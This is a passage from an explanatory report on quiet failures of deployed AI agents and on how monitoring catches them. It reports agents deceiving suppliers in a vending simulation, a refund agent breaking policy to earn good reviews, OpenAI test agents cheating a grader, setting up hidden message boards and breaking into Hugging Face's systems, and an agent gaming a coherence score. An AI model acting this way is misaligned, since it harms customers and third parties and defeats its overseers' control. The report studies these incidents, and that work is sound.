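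The current version lasts a simulated year and starts agents with $500. It adds late and failed deliveries, hostile suppliers and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, but this isn't a measured result. The balances show that these agents coped with the disruptions well enough to make money, but not how many problems they noticed or how long that took.

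In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged a bank balance of $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, and all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The simulation scores only the bank balance, not how the agents made the money, so the deception is reward hacking if the owner wanted an honest business. Opus 5.5 had by far the lowest cheating rate of the nine agents in CheatBench, but that evidently did not carry over to negotiating with suppliers.

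The record with real customers is mixed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000 before costs. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs launched in mid-2025, Claude ran a small office shop in San Francisco. According to IntuitionLabs, the first phase was unprofitable and the second went better, but Anthropic had made several changes at once, so it is hard to know which helped.

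Another agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. Customers were partly to blame, since *Wall Street Journal* reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The trial is therefore better evidence of how well agents resist manipulation than of how well they adapt to ordinary change.

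The San Francisco store in that report had no customers and was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a better start for a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. But the article appeared after only two weeks, and some customers may have come out of curiosity.

In late November 2026, three of the newest models each started five real businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, as Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. A funeral programme business made two sales and lost $503. Over such a short period, ranking by profit favours the agent that spends the least, and the results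 can't show whether any of the agents would have adapted.

### Betting on a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over 120 matchdays of the English Premier League's 2023–24 season. Each agent started with the equivalent of £100,000, built a statistical model from past results and bet at real bookmakers' odds. It received new data after every matchday. Agents had to place at least one bet each matchday, which could be as small as a penny.

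The test takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet:

share of money to bet = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability of winning and r is the profit on each pound if the bet wins. Suppose a win brings a profit of £2 per pound and the agent's model puts the chance of winning at 40%. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.6) / 2, so the agent should bet 10% of its money. If the team's best striker has since broken a leg and the true chance is 30%, the result is negative and the agent should not bet. An agent with the old model still bets 10% of its money and loses an average of 10 pence per pound bet.

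All five models lost money on average betting on Premier League matches, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and only 3 of the 25 runs ended with a profit. Three teams had just been promoted from a lower division, and the data contained no Premier League matches for one of them, Luton. In 22 runs, the agent had no general method for dealing with promoted teams. An agent built on GLM-5 noticed the problem with Luton on the first day and stopped betting on its matches, but kept betting on those of the other two promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly recognised that something was wrong with its model's predictions but followed them anyway.

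Some agents lost track of the season. One Kimi K2.5 run produced six final reports while matches were still being played, and for about eighteen matchdays the agent behaved as if its work were over.

Agents that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average. Those that partially adapted lost 49.6%, and those that never adapted lost 70%. The comparison doesn't prove that adapting saved money, because the stronger models also adapted more. The paper is also inconsistent about how many agents never updated their statistical models. Its table lists 7 of the 25 runs, but the text refers to a majority.

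The bookmakers' odds include a margin of about 5.3%, so a model could adapt well and still lose money. But the researchers also scored the strategies against criteria from experts at betting funds, and the best model, Opus 4.6, earned only 26.5% of the points. Opus 4.6 got better returns in three further runs where it could read the criteria, so its earlier runs had probably not reached the limit of what the data allowed.

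An agent that bet a penny on each matchday would have beaten the average result of every model. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its own results that it had no advantage over the bookmakers and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. This was probably the best decision in the experiment. But the agent had most likely never had an advantage, so its original plan was flawed from the start rather than outdated.

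## What has gone wrong in systems already in use?

Automated systems have given away refunds, overproduced drinks, broken into another company's computers and driven into road construction zones. Some optimised the wrong metric, some acted on outdated information, and a few did both. The evidence is uneven. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining one incident, while two others are anecdotes about unnamed companies.

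### Refunds for good reviews

A customer talked a company's AI service agent into a refund that the rules didn't allow, then left a good review. The agent started granting more such refunds to earn more good reviews. The story comes from a March 2026 CNBC report by Barbara Booth, which many websites have retold. Future Humanism attributes the case to IBM, but the company that ran the agent has not been named. It is unclear how long the refunds continued, who first noticed them or what the company changed.

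A customer's review can affect an agent's later decisions only if it gets back to the agent, for example as a note in its memory, a running score or material for further training, because a language model doesn't learn from customers just by talking to them.

In a hypothetical case, 100 customers each ask for a $40 refund that the policy forbids. Ten would leave a good review if the agent refused them all, and 40 would if it paid them all. Paying them all therefore gets the company 30 extra good reviews for $4,000, or about $133 each. An agent that pursues only good reviews will pay every time, because the money isn't part of its metric. The reviews also become less useful to the company, since they reflect refunds more than good service.

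Alfredo Hickman, head of information security at Obsidian Security, told CNBC that the danger comes from AI systems doing exactly what they were told, even when that differs from what people meant. That describes the shop's ordering agent well. It fits the refund agent less well, because that agent broke its company's refund policy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in an internal evaluation rather than in a product with customers. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent has to retrieve a secret text, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards its public products have because it wanted to measure the models'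 full abilities.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents an impossible task. Some of these agents found a way to leave messages for others, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

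By then, most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they assumed the grader would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the main motive was to understand the grader, not to steal answers.

OpenAI's account differs somewhat. OpenAI (2026) first wrote in July that the agents had gone after test solutions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, still names this as a primary driver, but it also describes agents that continued the attack days after finding the right flag because they were worried about the grader. Both motives could be real, with the search for answers coming first.

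The agents were wrong about how the test was graded. They had read the published version, which checks how an agent obtained its flag, but OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores. This was reward hacking based on a false belief about the reward. The belief wasn't outdated, because it had never been true of OpenAI's version.

Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and letting them hand impossible tasks to a human might have helped. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated much less when it had that option.

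Some agents also showed goal drift: they stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever seemed useful to the group. Others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions but joined in anyway. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded it. The company says only that this may have contributed, and nobody has tested it by retraining the model without those rewards.

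An early warning sign came on 12 May, when an agent in training left the first known message for other agents. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. That incident began on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents brought down an internal software service. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

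The campaign lasted about four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI deactivated the main model, which it had never planned to release, and delayed some training runs. It also began to isolate its test environments more strictly and to use more computing power to monitor the agents' written reasoning. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. That is plausible, but OpenAI was responsible for the incident and reached this conclusion afterwards.

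The independent account has limits too. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact what they published, though they say they disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### Holiday labels

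The same CNBC report describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system failed to recognise the company's products in holiday labels. The system treated the unfamiliar labels as errors, and the factory made too many cans. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* gives roughly the same outline. Appalach AI's *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See* adds that the system classed the cans as defective, and that the company noticed only when its warehouse was full, after the factory had made hundreds of thousands of extra cans. These details vary between retellings, and the company is anonymous, so only the outline is reliable.

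A simple loop could produce this result. Suppose the system has to make 50,000 good cans, and a camera counts each can whose label it recognises. Production normally stops when the count reaches 50,000, but with the new labels the count stays at zero, so the system keeps ordering more cans. The plan depends on every good can looking like last month's, so it can fail this way even though the factory may be working perfectly and the metric may be sensible.

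That makes it a stale plan, like the shop agent's rule of 40 packs. But the shop's supplier was an outsider, whereas the drinks company presumably chose its own labels. Somebody there knew about the change before the first can left the production line, but the information didn't reach the system that depended on it, or the system couldn't use it.

### Amazon's old wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon says an AI tool played a part in one of the incidents that its staff reviewed afterwards. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon doesn't say whether this caused the six-hour outage, although many headlines linked the two.

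A person stood between the tool and the website, so no agent acted alone here. But the error is the same as in the shop, where an instruction stayed in use after the facts behind it had changed. *Governing AI Agents*, an article from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, calls the error a hallucination in one place and a misreading of outdated documentation in another. The fix depends on which description is right. If the wiki contained the bad advice, somebody needs to update it, but if the tool made the advice up, a current wiki might not have helped. Amazon's word "inferred" is consistent with some of both.

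Amazon disputes press reports about how large a part AI played in the outages. The *Financial Times* reported that an early version of a document prepared for a meeting about them named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting (recounted in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon says that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper has corrected some of its claims.

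These statements can both be true. A change can be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer follows a tool's advice, and the document covered several months while Amazon's denial covers about a week. Amazon's explanation of the one incident is a little hard to follow. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error do more damage than it should have, but also says the error was following an AI tool's bad advice.

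They also disagree about what changed afterwards. According to the Wharton article, Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance but introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. CNBC obtained an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean extra approvals, automatic checks or slower releases, so the note doesn't show which account is right.

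The outage was obvious to anyone who tried to buy something. It is unclear how long the wiki page had been wrong, which matters more for the next incident. An outdated page does no harm until a person or tool relies on it.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis had repeated trouble with freeway construction in 2026, even after the company changed their software. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* explains that the basic difficulty is adjusting when a car's map no longer matches the road. A lane that was open in the morning may be full of workers and machinery by night.

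The company's account of the first incidents is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. It gives this sequence:

1. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix, in six separate incidents. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures.
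2. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
3. On 16 June, Waymo began to install new software to make its cars better at recognising construction zones and more careful around them. It covered 3,871 vehicles, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo resumed public freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

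California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who stressed that the new incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrections. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets as well. It also filed a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles and follows 11 entries into closed freeway lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

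Waymo's filing attributes the spring incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves into a closed lane to avoid a slow truck may have correctly detected that the lane is closed. In that case, a more up-to-date map wouldn't help, and engineers would have to change how the car weighs one danger against another, which is closer to fixing a metric.

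Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the April incidents the day after the last of them, so the company noticed quickly. Finding a correction that would also work in the next closure was harder. Waymo may have had a similar problem with school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed. The update was meant to make the cars wait behind school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, but most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

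Waymo says that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It also says that nobody reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. If so, its crash figures would not include these incidents, because a trip in which a car drives past workers at speed without hitting anyone counts as safe.

### Two older cases

Knight Capital and Zillow suffered large losses from automated decisions years before companies began to use agents built on language models. Knight's trading software followed fixed rules, and Zillow combined statistical price estimates with human judgement. These losses show how the same failures can arise without a language model.

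On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American stock trading firm, flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight had written a new program for a service that was about to start at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch it on, the programmers reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new program on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, where the signal still started Power Peg.

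Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once it had bought or sold enough. But Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When staff noticed the flood of orders, they misunderstood what their own system was doing and removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made things worse, because those servers then started Power Peg as well. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

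In 2018 the American property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that used price estimates to buy houses, repair them and resell them. It depended on predicting prices several months ahead. For example, if the company paid $400,000 for a house, spent $15,000 on repairs and selling costs, and sold it for the forecast price of $420,000, it would make $5,000. If the sale price came in 4% below the forecast, it would lose $11,800.

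In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought almost 10,000 homes, many for more than it later expected to sell them for. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and announced in November that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The problem showed up in the company's own figures after several months of purchases, because a bad purchase looks like any other until the company revises its forecast or sells the house.

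An outdated forecast may not have been Zillow's only problem. Press reports at the time said managers wanted to buy more homes and raised offers above what the pricing system recommended. If so, Zillow was also pursuing a bad proxy, the number of homes it bought, which even a perfect forecast would not have fixed.

### The failures nobody hears about

Cases like these become public when they are expensive or when outsiders can see them, as with a shopping site that stops working or a taxi among road workers. The public record therefore undercounts quiet failures, such as an agent that slowly loses money or gives slightly bad advice. The shop's agent lost $5 a day on coffee, which is too little to make the news even if the owner found out.

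Companies also have little reason to announce a failure they can end without publicity. Starbucks dropped an AI system for counting milk, syrups and other supplies after about nine months, following reports that its counts were inaccurate. Fortune (2026) describes this as a quiet retirement, and Starbucks called it an operational decision. This is about the closest public case to the shop's ordering agent, but it became news largely because Starbucks is famous, and the same decision by a small café would go unreported.

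A survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries suggests that many cases stay private. Stacker reports that 74% of the companies that used AI agents to communicate with customers had shut one down or rolled it back. The figure needs some caution because Sinch, the company behind the survey, sells communications technology and may benefit from the impression that other companies' agents fail. A rollback can also have many causes besides a bad metric or a stale plan. But even a small fraction of those rollbacks would far outnumber the cases described publicly.

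The public record can greatly understate how common quiet failures are. Suppose that of 1,000 deployments, 50 fail loudly and 200 fail quietly. If half of the loud failures and 1% of the quiet ones become public, people will hear of 25 loud failures and 2 quiet ones. Quiet failures would then make up four in five of all failures but fewer than one in ten of the known ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

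The same bias affects who seems to notice failures. The public rarely hears about a problem that a company catches and corrects on the first day, so the cases above, in which outsiders often noticed or acted first, are weak evidence that companies' own monitoring rarely works. Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, is an exception because the company ran it partly to publish what went wrong. For ordinary work, Transluce's study of real programming sessions is better evidence than any collection of incidents, because the researchers looked at the sessions whether or not anybody had complained.

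Reports of these incidents come from security firms and consultants, who profit when AI failures seem common, and from companies such as Amazon, which benefit when AI seems not to be at fault. Only security firms or consultants have reported the refund and drinks cases, and no named company has confirmed or denied them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system pursued | What was missing or had changed | How long it ran | Who noticed | What changed afterwards |
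|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent (reported in 2026) | Good reviews | The metric ignored the cost of refunds | Unknown | Unclear; one retelling credits IBM | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (2026) | A passing score on a security test | Many tasks were impossible, and the agents misunderstood the grader | 68 days from first message to OpenAI's alert; the attack took about four and a half days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI deactivated the main model and tightened isolation and monitoring |
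| Drinks maker (reported in 2026) | Probably a set number of good cans | Holiday labels that the system didn't recognise | Unknown | The company, when its warehouse was full, in one retelling | Unknown |
| Amazon (2026) | An engineer's task, with advice from an AI tool | The wiki page was outdated | Six hours for the longest outage, which may have had another cause | Shoppers could see the longest outage at once | Amazon updated its guidance; accounts of new reviews conflict |
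| Waymo (2026) | A safe trip along the freeway | Lanes had closed, and the cars may have given construction too little weight | April to November, with pauses | Waymo in April; California's DMV acted in November | New software in June; a freeway ban and a second recall in November |
| Knight Capital (2012) | Completed customer orders | One server had an old program whose counter no longer worked | 45 minutes | Staff, after overlooking 97 emails | A $12 million penalty and an outside review |
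| Zillow Offers (2021) | Profit from reselling homes, and perhaps the number of homes bought | Sale prices fell short of the forecasts | Several months | Zillow, in its own figures | Zillow closed the business |

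## Which measurements reveal the failure?

A typical service dashboard shows whether an agent is running, how fast it responds, how many tasks it completes and how often its software reports an error. These numbers stay normal in both failures, because none of them depends on what the agent is pursuing or on whether its facts are current. For the shop's coffee, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Healthy agent | Wrong metric | Outdated plan |
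|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the supplier accepts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Software errors | None | None | None |
| Stock cost per pack sold | 40 cents | 12.5 cents | 30 cents |
| Coffee customers who leave without any | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Profit per day | $36 | $31 | $18.50 |

Only the last two rows reveal a problem.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service keeps running, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. A dashboard of uptime and speed covers only operational monitoring. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and mainly lists unsolved problems. Participants complained of missing standards and baselines, and some didn't know how anyone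 was supposed to respond when a monitor found an anomaly.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system that kept running when it should have stopped. It looked up profiles from another service. When that service began to time out, the software filled in cached or default values, which had the right format but lacked important fields, and the system wrongly approved some requests. The logs showed no failures. Someone found the problem only by comparing the times of slow responses with changes in the decisions. Pandey gives no figures for this case.

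In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) applies the title phrase to any failure during which every measurement in use looks normal, and classes 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents this way. The sample is small, and Pandey helped check the classifications, so Bajaj's and Pandey's papers aren't independent evidence. Bajaj also distinguishes failures that a known monitor would have caught, had anyone installed it, from failures that no available signal could have revealed. For example, if the shop takes orders online, its database already contains the unfilled ones, but if customers see an empty shelf and leave, no record exists until somebody stands there and counts them.

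### Measures outside the agent's score

That count at the shelf is a held-out measure. It reveals a wrong metric within days of the first shortage, because the agent's score improves while the count gets worse. It reveals an outdated plan just as quickly, but the owner can't tell from the count which of the two failures has happened.

As with Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests, a gap between the score and the held-out measure doesn't prove that the agent gamed anything. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which also uses visible and hidden programming tests, therefore counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns a fixed answer designed to pass them. The gap does give an owner a reason to read the trace, which should show whether the agent needs a better metric or more skill.

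A paired metric is a second number that gets worse when somebody games the first, such as the share of unfilled orders alongside stock cost. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, added one after an agent at Amazon had gamed its score. The agent ran experiments on how to sort millions of books into groups, subgroups and still smaller groups. Its score was

coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

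where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of the books within a group at each of the three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise the score just by making more and smaller groups, until the deepest ones shrank to single books. Nobody can browse a hierarchy like that. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were.

The extra measures exposed the bad trade-off but didn't lead the agent to a good one. None of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met the team's standards for coherence, genre purity and group size at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the three goals conflict. That is plausible, although the agent may have missed a solution. In either case, somebody had to decide how much coherence to give up, because the metrics couldn't settle that question.

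A paired metric can also miss the harm it was meant to show. If the shop's website marks coffee as sold out, nobody can order it, so the share of unfilled orders stays at zero while the shop loses sales. The number of hours each product is out of stock would be safer to pair with stock cost.

### A group the agent doesn't handle

Profit measures the target more directly than either of those, but when it falls, the owner needs to know why. Suppose the agent orders a randomly chosen half of the shop's products, and staff order the rest by the old rule. At first each product earns $36 a day. Then a competitor opens across the road, and daily profit falls to $29 on each of the agent's products and $34 on each of the others. The competitor probably accounts for $2 of the $7 fall on the agent's products, and the agent for the other $5.

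This comparison is slow. If the daily gap between the groups has a standard deviation of $20, its average over n days has a standard error of $20/√n, so it takes 64 days for a $5 average gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The groups can also affect each other. A customer who finds no coffee may buy tea instead, which makes the staff's half look better than it is.

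The comparison is better at revealing a wrong metric than an outdated plan. If the staff also believe that delivery takes three days, both halves of the shop run out of stock at the same time and the comparison shows no difference.

### Reading a random sample

In a random audit, a reviewer examines a few randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anything looked wrong. Random audits matter most where an agent works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a system that would report healthy X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would then lose their audits for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, and they could not rely on incident reports, because staff seldom file them for medical devices. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has passed as normal.

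The necessary sample depends on how rare the failure is. If a share p of sessions contains a severe failure, then

chance that n random sessions include at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 2% of sessions, close to the rate Transluce found for severe overselling, reading 149 sessions gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A team that reads ten sessions a day would take 15 days. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions, the team would need to read 2,995 sessions, which would take about ten months.

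All this assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, the team needs 299 sessions instead of 149. The shop's agent fails in every session, so a reviewer who checked the shelf would find the failure after sampling just one. But someone who read only the trace could miss it in all 149 sessions, because the trace would show sensible orders placed on time.

In the agent system that Wu studied, people reading the output as ordinary users found about 70% of the silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of them. This comparison understates what the tests catch, since any failure they caught early never became a silent one. Still, reading what the agent delivers takes only half an hour a week, and Wu reports that this routine kept finding more failures than the automated checks did.

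### Checking what the plan rests on

An outdated plan is easier to catch before it does harm, because the owner can test its assumptions directly. If every assumption has a source and a date, software can list the ones that nobody has confirmed within the checking interval worked out earlier. The date must show when the assumption was last checked against the live source. A program that rereads a cached copy of the supplier's website every morning will keep putting a new date on "three days", even if the supplier has changed the figure.

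Automatic checks are good at catching broken information but poor at catching outdated information. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a check on whether each tool result has a form that the tool could have returned. It raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, nearly always within one step. But it can't catch a wrong value that looks plausible, such as an incorrect delivery time of "three days", because the form is valid. Catching that kind of error requires checking the value against an outside reference.

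The shop has such a reference in its own deliveries. The agent orders when 40 packs are left and expects the van three days later. If the software compares each delivery with the plan, it can raise an alarm at the end of the third day, when ten packs are still on the shelf. The alarm comes too late to prevent this shortage, but in time to prevent the next one. A single late delivery may have a one-off cause, such as a puncture, so the alarm should prompt a call to the supplier before anyone changes the ordering rule.

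Checks also fail silently. For months, 67 checks in Wu's system ran no code and reported success every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing the check pass. During another failure, which lasted 60 days, the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools from reading the files they were meant to examine. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. A shop could test its own monitor by entering a false delivery time in a copy of the plan.

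A check also cannot cover an assumption that nobody listed. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of a repeat in 13 of the 15.

### Drift in the inputs

A drift test compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. It can detect changes that nobody specified in advance, and it doesn't require knowing whether the agent's decisions were right. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and during the arrival of COVID-19. The diagnostic model's overall accuracy score stayed almost the same, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected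 the drift after a delay.

Such tests need a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues compared samples of 500 images, the test failed to detect even the largest increase in male patients they tried. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once they had replaced 40% of the sample with men. A small hospital could take months to collect that many X-rays, and a shop that sells ten packs of coffee a day has the same difficulty. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. Replacing 5% of the sample with young adults was enough for the test to detect a change, but with patients over 65 it took 30%.

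An input alarm doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model that predicted blood test results in an Amsterdam emergency department for a year. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its normal range, but the model's performance stayed within limits. The study had only twelve monthly scores, which varied widely, so it could have missed a modest decline. Even so, it suggests that operators shouldn't switch off an agent whenever its customers change. The shop would do better to monitor the few inputs its plan depends on, such as delivery times, than everything it can record.

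### Adding up small changes

Some changes are too small to stand out on any one day. Tests that compare one period with the next tend to miss them, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, which recommends the cumulative-sum test for gradual shifts. That test adds up the daily excess over a normal level:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance)

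Here x(t) is today's figure, the baseline is its normal value, and the allowance is an excess small enough to ignore. S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good days can't offset later bad ones. The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit, h.

Suppose the agent orders everything the shop sells, and the supplier that moved provides 6% of what customers order. Its products run out at different times, so on a typical day half of them are missing. Across the whole shop, unfilled orders rise from 4% to 7%. With an allowance of 1.5 points and h = 6, each day adds 7 − 4 − 1.5 = 1.5:

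| Day after the rise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

S reaches the limit on the fourth day and passes it on the fifth, when the alarm sounds. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 10% never sounds, because no single day reaches 10%.

The best allowance is half the change the owner wants to catch, according to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides. Here that change is three points, so the allowance is 1.5. With this allowance, the test detects a change of that size sooner than any other test with the same average time between false alarms. However, it can miss smaller changes. If unfilled orders rose only to 5%, each day would subtract half a point and S would stay at zero.

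Real figures also vary from day to day. Suppose the daily share of unfilled orders follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points, roughly what chance alone would produce with a hundred orders a day. A standard approximation then gives these averages:

| Alarm | Time between false alarms | Delay after the rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, h = 3 | 6 weeks | 2.7 days |
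| Cumulative sum, h = 6 | 15 months | 4.7 days |
| Cumulative sum, h = 9 | 12 years | 6.7 days |
| Fixed alarm at 10% | 2 years | 15 days |

With this variation, the fixed alarm eventually sounds on an unusually bad day, but it takes about three times as long as the cumulative sum with h = 6. Raising h by three points adds two days of delay and makes false alarms about ten times rarer, which is worthwhile for a shop with many products. If the shop ran a separate test on each of a thousand products with h = 6, it would get about two false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop checking them. With h = 9, it would get one every four or five days.

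An owner can also set a warning threshold and a stop threshold, as *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, recommends. The shop could have somebody check the deliveries when S passes 3 and suspend the agent when S passes 9. Neither threshold shows whether a change is worth acting on. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that a test with enough data will detect differences that are statistically significant but practically trivial.

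In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied cumulative-sum tests to two commercial AI tools for chest X-rays, using past images from British hospitals. They adjusted the expected rate of each finding for the patients' age and sex. For each finding, they simulated 5,000 runs without any real change and set the limit so that about 5% of them gave a false alarm. At that limit, a hospital running forty such tests should expect about two false alarms over the study period. The tests found little drift, but the researchers could report these results for only one of the two sites, because the system deleted raw data after 30 days and they had collected the other site's data too late.

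### Outcomes that arrive late

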